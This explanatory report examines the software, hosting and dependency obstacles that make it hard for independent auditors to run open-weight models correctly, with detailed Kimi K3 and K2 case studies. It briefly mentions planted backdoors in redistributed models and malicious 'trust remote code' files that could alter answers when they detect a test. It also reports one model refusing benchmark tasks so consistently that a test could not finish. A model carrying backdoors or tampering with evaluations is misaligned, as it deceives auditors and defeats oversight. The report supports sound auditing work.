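# Software and hosting barriers to independent auditing of open-weight AI models

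## What an outside auditor needs to run a released model

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download. These parameters, or weights, are numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to an input. The developer may also publish the code and training data, or keep both private. Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight language models. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude are closed-weight models, which outsiders can use only through interfaces the developer controls.

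Outside testers can examine an open-weight model without asking for permission. Companies with closed models typically give external evaluators limited access, technical information and time, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) credits the release of the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier. But testers must first turn the downloaded files into a running model that behaves like the developer's own copy, and they have to get much of the necessary software, hardware and know-how elsewhere.

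### What independent audits look for

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as independent when the evaluators can choose their methods, interpret their results and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or infrastructure provider. It also requires that the evaluators be able to run and repeat their tests, and that their institution be able to sustain the work. Software and hosting most directly affect the ability to run and repeat tests.

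An audit of an open-weight model can consist of an outside party running the model, testing it and publishing the result. The word "audit" often means something much larger. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as an examination of an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims, and the kind it proposes for leading developers relies on non-public information.

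Some of these audits test for dangerous capabilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested two open-weight models on 70 short hacking tasks and on attacks against simulated networks, one of which takes 32 steps to compromise. GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier.

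Other audits test the safeguards meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. The nonprofit SaferAI also did this with GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use-biology tasks, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

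Auditors also look for behavior that a casual user would not notice. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) gives discrimination, deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as examples. Backdoors, harmful behaviors that someone has planted in a model, are a particular worry with open weights. A model may be modified and redistributed many times, and Casper and colleagues point out that any party along the way could introduce one.

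### Release is not access

In an early classification of release methods, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places AI systems on a six-level scale from fully closed to fully open. The fifth level is "downloadable," but Solaiman notes that permission to download a model does not give everyone full access to it, because a large model will not run on ordinary hardware.

Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, turned the caveat into a framework. Release, in their terms, settles whether a component such as the weights, the code or the training data is available. Access covers the practical needs that someone must meet in order to use it. They divide access along three axes:

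- Resourcing is the ability to host and serve the system, which comes down mostly to hardware and money.
- Technical usability is the ability to operate it, and depends on interfaces, APIs (programming interfaces through which one program sends requests to another), software libraries, legible code and the user's own skill.
- Utility is what a person can get out of the system once it runs, given the languages and media it handles, the length of input it accepts and the quality of its documentation.

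The axes overlap, as the framework's designers acknowledge. For example, fine-tuning (training a model further on new data) takes both computing power and skill. The framework also classifies obstacles without measuring how often each one stops anyone. It is useful here because it separates problems that need different solutions. A grant for computing time doesn't help an auditor who lacks a library that the model's code depends on. Solaiman and colleagues observe that the code is largely unrunnable without it.

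Someone who only wants to send prompts may find a closed model easier to study than an open one. The developers of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet host those models themselves, while Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3 each need a server full of data-center processors. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that some researchers may prefer closed models for this reason, although open models allow work on their internals that closed ones do not.

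### From checkpoint to score

An auditor who has downloaded a language model needs eight things to publish its score on a set of test questions, including the score itself.

1. The checkpoint is the set of files that holds the model's trained parameters.
2. The configuration is a small file that names the model's architecture and gives its dimensions, such as the number of layers.
3. The model code is the program that defines the layers and computations and so turns the checkpoint into a working model.
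4. The inference engine, for example vLLM or SGLang, loads the model onto the hardware and answers requests efficiently.
5. The chat template converts a conversation, with its tools and instructions, into the exact sequence of tokens (words and word fragments) that the model's training used.
6. The parser separates the model's raw output into reasoning, answer and tool calls, which are requests to use an outside program.
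7. The harness puts the test questions or tasks to the model and scores the results.
8. The score is the number that the auditor reports, such as the share of tasks solved or of harmful requests refused.

A model's checkpoint, configuration and code depend on one another. Hugging Face, which hosts open models for download, also maintains Transformers, a widely used library of model code. Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains that the code first builds a model from the configuration with random parameters, and the library then loads the checkpoint into it. Without matching code, the checkpoint can't be run. When Transformers has no code for a new architecture, the developer can ship its own with the checkpoint. The user must then explicitly allow that code to run. Hugging Face warns that such code could be malicious and recommends fixing the exact revision, since the code may change later.

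An inference engine needs its own implementation of a model's code or a way to use an existing one. vLLM's *Supported Models* tells users to find the architecture name in the model's configuration file and look it up in a list. If the name isn't there, vLLM may still be able to run the Transformers implementation or compatible code from the developer. Otherwise, someone has to write an implementation. Engineers say an engine has day-0 support for a model if it can run the model on the day the weights are released. They check new implementations against the developer's own, which is called the reference implementation.

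Using the wrong chat template can degrade a model's output without causing a crash. A language model continues a sequence of tokens, and the template adds special markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. These markers differ between Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, even though developers fine-tuned both from the same base model. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* warns that using the wrong markers makes performance drastically worse, though it gives no figures. If the marker that opens the model's reply is missing, the model may continue writing the user's message.

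Parsers differ between model families too. vLLM's *Reasoning Outputs* lists separate ones for DeepSeek R1, GLM-4.5, Qwen3 and several others, and the operator has to name the right one when starting the engine. vLLM parses tool calls only from the answer, not from the reasoning. If a mismatched parser labels a tool call as reasoning, the call never runs, and the harness records that the model failed to act.

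Finally, the auditor makes choices in setting up the harness that can affect the score. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 science questions, and finds that they differ in prompt wording and in default temperature, the setting that controls randomness. Varying both on gpt-oss produced average scores from 74% to 80%, a range within the noise for such a short test. Tests of agents are more sensitive to setup. They need a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and lets it act over many steps. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold shifted the score of the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%.

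No single party maintains everything needed to run a released model. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in August 2025 that open models tend to be released as opaque weights with "loose instructions for running them on a single platform", and that most labs leave format conversions to the community and hosting companies.

### Two routes to a running model

An auditor can self-host the model or pay a provider to run it. Self-hosting means running the model on hardware the auditor owns or rents, including cloud servers. A provider is a company that runs the model and sells access to it through an API. The provider handles every part of the chain from the checkpoint to the parser, and the auditor supplies only the harness.

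Self-hosting lets the auditor keep the model version fixed for as long as they want and keep the test questions private. Solaiman and colleagues add that fine-tuning is unrestricted. Self-hosting also permits white-box tests, which read or change the model's internal values or parameters. However, it is less convenient, costs a good deal of money, and makes the auditor responsible for the whole setup. Quantization, which stores the parameters with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory, lowers the cost but can reduce performance somewhat, and the auditor may then be testing a slightly different model from the one the developer described.

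Testing through an API requires no hardware and little setup, but the auditor doesn't know exactly what is running. Models and versions behind an API can change without notice, and the prompts go to another company. The auditor is mostly limited to black-box testing, which uses only the model's inputs and outputs, although some APIs also return token probabilities or allow fine-tuning. The developer's own API, if there is one, could serve as a reference for how the model should perform. Epoch AI says it often comes with weaker data-security guarantees than other providers offer, so evaluators with secret test questions may avoid it. AISI did not use the developers' own services for the open-weight models in its cyber tests.

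How much an auditor loses by using an API instead of the weights depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks as auditors and varied their size, their number of queries and their level of access to the model. More queries and a larger auditing network helped more than deeper access in estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people. Deeper access was decisive in catching a developer who passes off the response to one input as the response to another. In a third experiment, on lies told by four open-weight language models, most of the benefit of internal access came from the first layer they opened. The first two experiments used small classifiers built for the purpose, so they are weaker evidence about large language models than the third. Still, they suggest that an API may be enough for a bias audit but not for detecting deception.

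### Why the barrier is easy to miss

A license permits an auditor to use a model's weights, but the auditor still needs working code and a machine to run it on.

Download counts give some indication of interest in a model, but they don't measure how many people got it to run, let alone tested it. Casper and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b at over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts requests for one designated file, by default the small configuration file. A large checkpoint comes in many pieces, and counting each one would inflate the total. But a script can add to the count without fetching any weights. Even a HEAD request counts, although it asks only for information about a file and not its contents.

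Research on auditing can also overlook this problem. Brundage and colleagues limit their proposals to closed-weight models. A footnote explains that their framework is meant to work around access challenges that open-weight models do not always present, and gives other reasons, such as the different safeguards that open models need. The point about access is fair when it comes to the developer's permission, but a reader could easily conclude that publishing the weights gives auditors all the access they need.

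### No audit, a late or narrower audit, a wrong result

If any step from checkpoint to score fails, there may be no audit. This outcome is the hardest to study because nobody publishes a report on a test that never ran. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that only one of 37 open-weight model families met all four of the evaluation approaches they propose, but this count doesn't show whether people tried to run a model and failed or never tried.

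Perhaps more often, the audit happens but comes late or covers less than the auditor intended. Evaluators who rely on providers must experiment until they can reproduce a model's known scores. Epoch AI calls this work one of the main reasons that evaluations of open models take so long, and says it slows down hobbyists and academics, among others. Epoch also found that providers served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, even though new models are the ones people most want tested. Delay does more harm with an open model than with a closed one, because a developer cannot recall weights that others have already copied. An audit covers less when the auditor drops whatever the setup cannot support, such as white-box tests or tasks that need very long answers.

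An audit can also run to the end and give a wrong result, and there may be no visible sign of a problem. For example, Epoch AI tested gpt-oss, which lets the user choose among three levels of reasoning effort, on Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. The effort setting did not arrive correctly, and all three levels performed the same.

The direction of the error depends on the test. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a faulty deployment will usually make the model look weaker, and therefore safer, than it is. In a test of safeguards, it could make the model look safer, if the harness counts empty replies as refusals, or less safe, if a wrong chat template weakens refusals that the model learned in a different format. An auditor can catch some of these faults beforehand with a conformance test, which checks whether the deployment reproduces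 the developer's reference outputs or scores. Epoch's attempts to match known scores are an informal version of this test, and they work only where trustworthy scores exist.

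## Model code that standard software cannot run

A checkpoint is only a collection of named arrays of numbers, so it can't run without matching model code. The names and sizes of the arrays limit what that code could do with them but don't determine it.

The Transformers library reads a model's type from the configuration file and looks up the matching class. DeepSeek V3.2 has one, and Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V3.2* shows how to load the model with a few lines of standard code. If no class matches and the user has not allowed code from the developer, loading stops with an error.

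vLLM can draw on three kinds of model code, which PyTorch's *Hardware-Agnostic Models in vLLM* describes:

- "Flat" definitions contain optimizations for a particular model on particular hardware. All the frontier models that vLLM added in the months before September 2026 use them.
- Older definitions assemble a model from general-purpose layers that many models share.
- The Transformers backend imports a model from Hugging Face's library and substitutes vLLM's own layers where it can.

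An auditor whose model fits none of these can run the developer's code, wait for the engine's maintainers to add the model, or write a port, which is a new implementation for that engine. Porting to vLLM has traditionally meant building the model from the shared layers and writing it so that PyTorch's compiler can trace all of it. Each new kernel (a small program that runs on the graphics processor) also needs a declaration of which data it changes. PyTorch calls this work "a tax on model development" and says it falls on whoever adds the model, including users who add their own.

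Many new models avoid most of that work because they closely resemble older ones. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was so similar to models SGLang already served that most of the engine's code worked for it. Its successor, Kimi K3, did not closely resemble the models SGLang already served.

### What Kimi K3 changed

Moonshot AI published the weights of K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters in 93 layers, on July 27, 2026. Auditors would have good reason to test it, because Moonshot's *Kimi K3* reports scores near those of leading closed models of that month, such as 93.5% on GPQA-Diamond against 94.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The most detailed accounts of what it took to run K3 come from the two engines' teams: vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* and, for SGLang, LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3*.

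The biggest change is in how K3 keeps track of earlier text. In ordinary attention, the model compares each new token with all the tokens before it, so the engine stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every token it has processed. This store, the KV cache, grows with the text, but its entries never change once computed. Much of the serving software relies on this. For example, if a thousand test questions start with the same instructions, the engine can process the instructions once and reuse the entries for every request, a technique known as prefix caching.

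In 69 of K3's layers, Moonshot replaced ordinary attention with Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which keeps a summary of fixed size and overwrites it at every token. The other 24 layers use a compressed form of ordinary attention. The fixed size makes K3's context window of a million tokens practical, but the overwriting breaks the assumption that stored entries never change. Once the engine reads past the shared instructions, it can't reverse the calculation to recover the summary as it stood at the end of them, so it has to save a copy before continuing. Copying at every token would use far too much memory. By LMSYS's figures for a model split across eight processors, one request's KDA summaries take about 54 MB on each processor, while the other 24 layers together need about 27 KB per token.

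vLLM therefore keeps copies only at selected points. It always keeps the one at the end of a prompt, because an agent's next turn usually starts by replaying the previous prompt, and the operator can add more at regular intervals, for example every 32,000 tokens. The engineers also had to change how the engine finds a match. Previously, two requests with almost identical prompts could fail to share anything, because the shared part did not fill a whole memory block of several thousand tokens. Even after this work, vLLM left prefix caching off by default for K3 at launch while the design continued to change.

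K3 uses attention residuals, which change what each layer passes to the next. In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total and passes the total on. K3 also saves results from earlier groups of layers, and each later step takes a weighted mix of them, with weights that depend on the token. SGLang's standard layer code could not handle these saved results, so its engineers wrote special code paths for K3. They had the same problem with Megatron, which they used to fine-tune the model. Megatron sends a single array between machines when a model is split across them, so the team packed the running total and the saved results into one array and unpacked them on the receiving machine.

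K3's expert layers are also unconventional. In a mixture-of-experts model, most of the parameters belong to many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Each of K3's expert layers has 896 experts and uses 16 per token. Conventional experts receive each token at the model's full width, but K3 first compresses it from 7,168 numbers to 3,584. K3's experts also apply a new function, SiTU, instead of the SwiGLU used in K2.5. LMSYS found that none of SGLang's existing expert kernels worked without changes. vLLM had a fast kernel for four-bit weights like K3's, but the kernel did not support SiTU, so vLLM would have fallen back to a slower one.

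According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, SiTU is almost identical to SwiGLU near zero but levels off at 100 for large inputs. A port that kept SwiGLU by mistake would be nearly right for small values and wrong for large ones, which would be much harder to notice than a crash.

Some of this work was needed only to make K3 run faster. An engine without prefix caching should give the same answers, only more slowly. LMSYS's first working version produced 44.3 tokens per second for a single request, and many optimizations later it reached 112.5. An auditor with a few hundred short questions could have used the slow version. In a long agent test, the engine may have to reread hundreds of thousands of tokens at each step, so the optimizations could determine whether the test is affordable. But even the slow version needed new code for the attention layers, residuals, experts, image input and K3's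 unusual prompt format.

### Work that began before the release

Both engines could run K3 on the day its weights came out because their teams had started work earlier, with Moonshot's help. According to a preview that vLLM (2026) published between the model's announcement and the release of its weights, Moonshot shared architectural details in advance and contributed the initial integration of the model and an implementation of prefix caching for KDA. NVIDIA wrote several kernels, and AMD prepared a version for its own chips. A few deployment partners, approved by both Moonshot and the vLLM team, tried out the code before the weights were public. LMSYS also worked with Moonshot and NVIDIA.

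The vLLM team proposed the gap between announcement and release. A developer launching a frontier model is still finishing its products, evaluations and documentation, so volunteers who must be ready at the same time face a shifting deadline. The gap let Moonshot freeze the final checkpoint and configuration first, so that vLLM's developers could test their engine against the files users would download. The team has urged other model developers to leave a similar gap.

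This gives auditors working software on the first day, but it also makes them dependent on a relationship they aren't part of. The partners that vLLM and LMSYS thank by name are mostly chipmakers and hosting companies, and none is an auditing organization. Moonshot was also an unusually cooperative developer. It had used vLLM internally at scale, and vLLM had supported Kimi K2, K2 Thinking, K2.5 and Kimi Linear from the day each was released. K3's release is therefore weak evidence of how long an auditor would wait for software that runs an equally unusual model from a developer without such ties, or from one that didn't want its model tested.

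Advance access also lets the engine's team check its work against the developer's. vLLM's implementation scored 93.9% on GPQA-Diamond at the highest reasoning effort, while Moonshot reports 93.5%. The difference is less than one of the test's 198 questions. This is reasonable evidence that the main computation is right, at least for single questions with text answers, but much weaker evidence that tool use or very long inputs work correctly.

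### Wrong code that runs

Software that doesn't recognize a model usually stops with an error, but a port with a small mistake may run normally, as in an example from SGLang's work on K3.

The mistake was in speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a model. A small draft model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps the ones it accepts. With ordinary attention, the engine can delete the cache entries for rejected guesses, but a KDA layer would already have overwritten its summary with them. SGLang's engineers therefore left the last confirmed summary unchanged during the check and saved the inputs from each guessed step. After the check, the engine replays only the accepted steps.

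The replay needs the value of a gate, which controls how much of the old summary the layer keeps. An early version of the code recalculated the gate with a slightly different formula from the main computation. LMSYS reports that every output looked correct while the internal state "quietly drifted underneath". The corrected version reuses the gate values from the checking pass, and the resulting state matches that of ordinary processing bit for bit.

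The error affected only speculative decoding, an optional speedup, so an auditor who left that off would not have encountered it. LMSYS doesn't report how large the drift became or whether it changed any benchmark score. Still, the error shows that reading a sample of answers is a poor way to check an implementation. A short test may not be much better, because an error that builds up token by token can grow far less in a short solution than in an agent's work over hundreds of thousands of tokens. SGLang's team checked its later speed improvements on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with short solutions.

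Settings can also corrupt a model's output without an error message. The setup notes in vLLM's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* warn users of AMD chips not to turn on one option by itself. vLLM ignores that option when it arranges the expert weights in memory, so vLLM and AMD's library can use different arrangements, which corrupts the output.

The usual way to catch errors in a port is to compare it with the developer's reference implementation. But the reference can be wrong, as it was for DeepSeek V3.2-Exp, an experimental model from 2025. To reduce computation on long inputs, this model uses a component called the indexer to select which earlier tokens the main attention processes. Both components encode a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers, a method called rotary position embedding. The main attention pairs neighboring numbers, while the indexer needs each number in the first half of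 the array to be paired with its counterpart in the second half.

On November 17, 2025, DeepSeek said in a notice on the model card that earlier versions of its demonstration code had handled this layout incorrectly in the indexer. DeepSeek said the mistake might have made the model perform worse, but did not say by how much. The mistake would not cause a crash, because both layouts use arrays of the same size.

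DeepSeek had published the demonstration code partly to help others understand the architecture. An engineer who copied it faithfully would have copied the error, and the copy would have passed a conformance test against the demonstration code's outputs. The notice concerns only the demonstration code and doesn't show that vLLM or SGLang had the same fault. An auditor could have caught the error by comparing scores with those from a separate implementation, but short questions might well have missed it because the indexer matters most when there is a lot of text to choose from.

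Comparing the internal values of two implementations is more sensitive than comparing their scores. In its fine-tuning work on K3, the SGLang team ran the same tokens through two versions of the software, recorded the values at every step and measured how far apart they were. The same arithmetic gives slightly different results on two sets of processors, so the team first measured this normal variation and then looked for larger differences. An outside auditor could use the same method, but would need two working implementations and the skill to interpret small discrepancies.

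### The "trust remote code" setting

Transformers and vLLM both have a setting, "trust remote code", that allows a developer's own code to run. When it is on, the software can download Python files from the model's repository and run them with the same permissions as the auditor's own programs.

Running Python code supplied with a model carries a different kind of risk from loading its weights. K3's checkpoint uses the safetensors format, which stores arrays of numbers and no executable code. A Python file can read other files on the machine, send data over the network or install more software. The danger is greater for auditors than for most users, because the code comes from the organization whose model they are testing, or from whoever last modified and redistributed the model. The auditor's machine may also hold secret test questions or, in a test of dangerous capabilities, hazardous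 material. Malicious code could copy these files, or change the model's answers when it detected a test, and the auditor would then publish a false result.

Testers in secure environments have good reason to refuse to run a model's custom code, or to run it only after someone has read it. Pinning the exact revision, as Hugging Face recommends, keeps the code from changing after the review. Running it in an isolated environment without a network connection limits what it can steal, although it could still tamper with the results. Each of these precautions takes time and expertise.

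K3 shows that day-0 support doesn't always remove the problem. In Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, the instructions for loading a copy of the model's repository turn on the setting that allows remote code. vLLM's launch command does too, even though vLLM has its own implementation of K3's layers, and vLLM does not explain why the command needs it. A tester with a strict rule against remote code would have to find another way to start the model.

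By contrast, Hugging Face's example for DeepSeek V3.2 does not use the setting, because the Transformers library includes the model's code. An auditor still has to trust the library, but its many users can inspect its code, which doesn't come from the model's developer when the model is loaded.

### Faster routes to working code

Widely used models can get software support almost as soon as they are released. vLLM supported DeepSeek V3.2-Exp and K3 on the day they were released. In October 2026, vLLM (2026) announced release-day support for MiniMax-M3.1-Flash on three families of NVIDIA and AMD processors.

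A company can benefit from launch-day software support without a deal with the model's developer. The hosting company Umans was outside Moonshot's partner program and had no advance briefing. According to Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero*, it downloaded the weights on July 27 like everyone else and was serving the model to customers that day. Its first setup was passing tool-calling tests within a day, and K3 became generally available on its service on August 1. Umans credits the support that vLLM and SGLang released on July 27.

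This is strong evidence that organizations other than selected partners can run a new architecture, though it comes from the company's own blog. But Umans was not a typical auditor. It processes a trillion tokens a week, already had its serving software running, and wrote its own patches for problems with memory allocation and one of the KDA kernels. It also relied on engine code that others had developed with early access. A small audit team could have used the same engine code, but would have had to find the hardware and deal with such problems itself.

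Some of the work on K3 will make later models easier to run. vLLM built its new caching system into the core of the engine, where other models that mix recurrent layers with ordinary attention can use it. Support for K3 also drew on work for earlier models, since vLLM had already introduced the option to keep cached states at intervals for DeepSeek V4 and others. An architecture that doesn't fit the software's assumptions at first may therefore be supported within about six months.

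vLLM's Transformers backend also helps auditors by letting them use one implementation, in Hugging Face's library, for both careful inspection and fast testing. For models such as Qwen3, it matches the speed of vLLM's native code, though auditors often care more about running a model correctly on ordinary hardware than about top speed.

However, the newest models rely less on shared code. PyTorch reports that the architectures of frontier open-weight models are "rapidly diverging"; DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, for example, reach a context of a million tokens by completely different methods. To make the best use of the latest processors, vLLM's developers are writing more flat definitions and expect to change the shared layers in ways that make them incompatible with PyTorch's compiler. They acknowledge that this could hurt people with older processors, less common chips or more unusual models.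 Their remedy is a second set of layers designed to run on any hardware. Across three recent models on NVIDIA's H100 processors, the average speed with these layers was within 3.4% of the native version's. If vLLM's developers maintain them, auditors who use these layers will lose little speed.

AI agents may eventually write the missing code. PyTorch describes coding agents as very effective at optimizing a specific model for specific hardware. It cites this as one reason for the move to flat definitions, saying that agents work best when their changes can't break other models. In November, *vLLM Singapore Meetup* (Simpson, 2026) reported that engineers at the meetup had shown kernels written by agents. But tuning a kernel is easier than porting a whole model, because the tuned kernel can normally be compared with a working version.

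OpenAI's figures suggest that writing serving code is still difficult for agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report summarized in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), estimates that in October the company's agents completed without human help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing inference and serving code.

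The 25% comes from OpenAI's own research work, not from a test of how well agents port open-weight models. It counts only unaided successes, whereas an auditor could guide the agent and correct its mistakes. Agents are also improving quickly. Their overall success rate on tasks of two to four hours was 23% in March and had doubled by October. An auditor with a capable agent may soon be able to get a first version of an unsupported model running without specialist engineers.

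Checking that version could then become the harder part of the job, because for a new architecture the only reference may be the developer's own code. Agents are well suited to running a port, comparing its outputs with a reference and correcting the code until they agree. But an agent that matched DeepSeek's original demonstration exactly would have reproduced the error in the indexer.

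## Undocumented dependencies, prompt formats and settings

An auditor with correct model code still needs compatible versions of the software it depends on, the prompt format used in training, and settings close to the developer's. Developers publish much of this information, but sometimes only as code or on pages that contradict one another.

### Software versions

Model code depends on other packages, which have their own dependencies. On NVIDIA hardware, the driver gives the operating system access to the graphics processors, CUDA runs computations on them, and PyTorch provides the basic mathematical operations. Kernel libraries add faster versions of some operations, and Transformers and the inference engine use all of these. Each package works only with certain versions of the others, so an update that one model needs can break another model.

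When Kimi K3 came out, vLLM's developers told users that "only Docker images are usable now" because of complicated dependencies. A Docker image, or container image, packages a program with exact versions of its libraries, so the host machine supplies little more than the driver and the core of the operating system. The K3 images relied on several pre-release packages, including a pre-release version of FlashInfer, a kernel library.

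A container image saves the auditor from assembling these packages, and anyone who keeps a copy can repeat the test later on the same software. It is less useful if the auditor's institution doesn't allow containers on its shared machines. Moonshot AI's K3 page on Hugging Face also shows a shorter recipe, which installs vLLM with Python's package installer and omits the options that name K3's parsers. An auditor who followed that recipe at launch would probably not have had a working setup.

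Moonshot put Kimi K2.6 on Hugging Face on April 20, 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Kimi K2.6* (2026). Its model card (the documentation page for a release) requires Transformers 4.57.1 or later, but below 5.0.0. The copy of the card in Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6* gives no reason for the upper limit. An auditor who also wants to test a model that needs Transformers 5 has to keep two separate installations. The limit may be out of date, since Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* now covers K2.5, which has the same architecture as K2.6.

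The range of compatible Transformers versions is even narrower on Huawei's Ascend processors. vLLM's *Kimi-K2.6* says that tool calls need Transformers 4.57.6 or lower, unless the user has version 0.21 or later of vLLM's Ascend software. With a newer Transformers version, the model would presumably still answer questions but its tool calls would fail, and an auditor could mistake that failure for a weakness of the model.

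The main processor also matters, because packages that contain compiled code need a separate build for each processor type. In *RECLAIM* (2026), AI agents tried to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers on NVIDIA GH200 machines, whose main processors use the Arm design. In the tests that supplied code to run, one agent, MiniMax-M2.7, had eight build failures, five of them from packages with no ready-made Arm build. DeepSeek V4 Flash worked around the same gaps, so a persistent engineer probably could have too.

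Installing the right software versions doesn't guarantee that a model will work. A user on Moonshot AI's page for K2.6 reported that the model wrote only exclamation marks once a prompt passed about 14,200 tokens. The user had followed the official recipe on eight B200 processors, with a version of Transformers inside the permitted range, and had checked all 64 weight files for damage. Adding 12 tokens to a prompt triggered the fault. The threshold fell as the server kept running, and prompts of 9,432 tokens that had worked hours earlier began to fail. The user never found the cause and withdrew the report. One unresolved report doesn't show that the fault is common, but an auditor with the same server could have run a benchmark of short questions without noticing it.

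### How often published models and code run

In *Bolo*, Li, Petrovic and Park (2026) report the best recent figures on whether Hugging Face models run as described. They tested 5,444 models that Transformers supports, that had more downloads than average and that were no larger than 16 GB. For each model, they copied the inference code and dependency list from Hugging Face's documentation and ran the code on a single NVIDIA A40 processor. On average across task types, 69.3% of the models ran. Installing missing packages raised the figure to 88%, so about three-fifths of the failures needed no change to the code. An AI agent that could rewrite the code raised it to 97.3%.

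"Ran" here means only that the program finished without an error. Some of the agent's programs did so without using the model, for example by printing a few meaningless lines. An automatic check flagged 91 of 481 programs that ran as fakes, and a human expert confirmed 67 of them. Li and colleagues have not yet tested whether the remaining programs give correct answers.

The survey covers popular models, which probably work more often than obscure ones. It also leaves out the large models that an auditor of dangerous capabilities would most want to test. Li and colleagues excluded the large models because engines like vLLM support them well. That is often true, but K3 needed special images even though vLLM supported it.

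Two smaller pieces of evidence also point to dependencies. *MADE* (2026), which describes an AI agent system that deploys published models automatically, examined every failed deployment. Half failed because the weights were missing or the system couldn't locate them, and most of the others because of missing packages or conflicts between the released code and the machine. Each failure was counted only under its first fault, so the deployments without weights might have failed again later. In *From Release to Adoption*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) read 8,373 issue reports from 31 software projects that reuse published models and found 840 that concerned the models. The problems included software environments, documentation and hardware limits, and developers took significantly longer to resolve these reports than others. The projects come from a July 2023 dataset, so most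 of the models are older and smaller than those that auditors test now. Earlier work by Jiang and colleagues, cited in *From Release to Adoption*, found that Hugging Face models often lacked important information and didn't perform as described.

Researchers also leave out settings when they publish results. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) examined 85 software-engineering articles that used language models. Only 29 gave the temperature, 14 gave other sampling settings, and eight did not identify the model. Five studies were fit for an attempt at reproduction, which failed for three and partly succeeded for two. These articles concern commercial models, and in at least four cases the company had since withdrawn the model. A company can't withdraw weights that an auditor has saved, but missing settings and scripts would also make results from an open-weight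 model hard to reproduce.

Model cards are often incomplete. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models in which 14% disclosed their training datasets, 18% gave information about bias and 32% specified a license. The sample includes many minor models, so the figures are a poor guide to leading releases, whose cards tend to be much longer. The figures also don't cover the information an auditor needs to run a model, such as library versions and the chat template.

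None of these studies followed safety audits, so they can't show how many audits failed or gave wrong results because of a missing package or setting. But based on their findings, an auditor testing many smaller models will probably have to repair some of them first. Repair has become cheap, at least for small models. Li and colleagues spent about $37 on an agent that got 97% of another 1,353 models to run, or 88.5% after removing programs that the check flagged as fake.

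### How a tool call gets lost

Suppose an auditor gives a model a web-search tool to see whether the model looks up something dangerous. Each search takes five steps.

1. The harness sends the conversation and a description of the tool to the inference engine as structured data.
2. The chat template turns this data into one sequence of tokens, which ends with the marker that opens the model's reply.
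3. The model writes its reasoning and then a tool call, made up of special markers, a name such as "functions.search:0" and the search terms.
4. The parser finds the markers, extracts the name and the search terms, and returns them to the harness as structured data.
5. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything through the template again.

If the template leaves out the last marker in step 2, or the parser doesn't recognize the name in step 4, the harness may record that the model didn't search, and the auditor may conclude that it was unwilling or unable to.

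vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how both faults occurred when an engineer first ran Kimi K2 on vLLM. Moonshot has published a test that sends 4,000 requests to a deployment and counts the valid tool calls. Moonshot's own API produced 1,286 valid calls and no invalid ones, while vLLM produced 218 valid calls.

Most of the loss came from the missing marker. K2's template function could add it, but only if an option was set, and the function did not declare that option as an input. For security reasons, vLLM passes a template only its declared inputs, so it dropped the option without an error message. The engineer found the fault by running the template separately and sending the finished prompt straight to the model, which eliminated most of the failures.

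A second fault affected conversations that already contained tool calls. When the model had called a tool without writing any text, vLLM converted the empty text into a list. The template was written for plain text, so it printed the list into the prompt as a fragment of code.

The third fault was in the parser, which looked for the tool's name between a dot and a colon. K2 sometimes wrote "search:2" instead of "functions.search:2", and without the dot the parser failed and discarded the call. Moonshot's engineers explained that K2 tends to do this when earlier calls in the conversation, perhaps from another system, use a different naming format. Moonshot's API renames those calls before the model sees them.

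After Moonshot corrected the template, valid calls rose to about 1,000 (vLLM reports both 971 and 1,007). More than 300 were still invalid, and the engineer found that K2 sometimes called tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's API prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model to the tools in the request. vLLM had no equivalent at the time.

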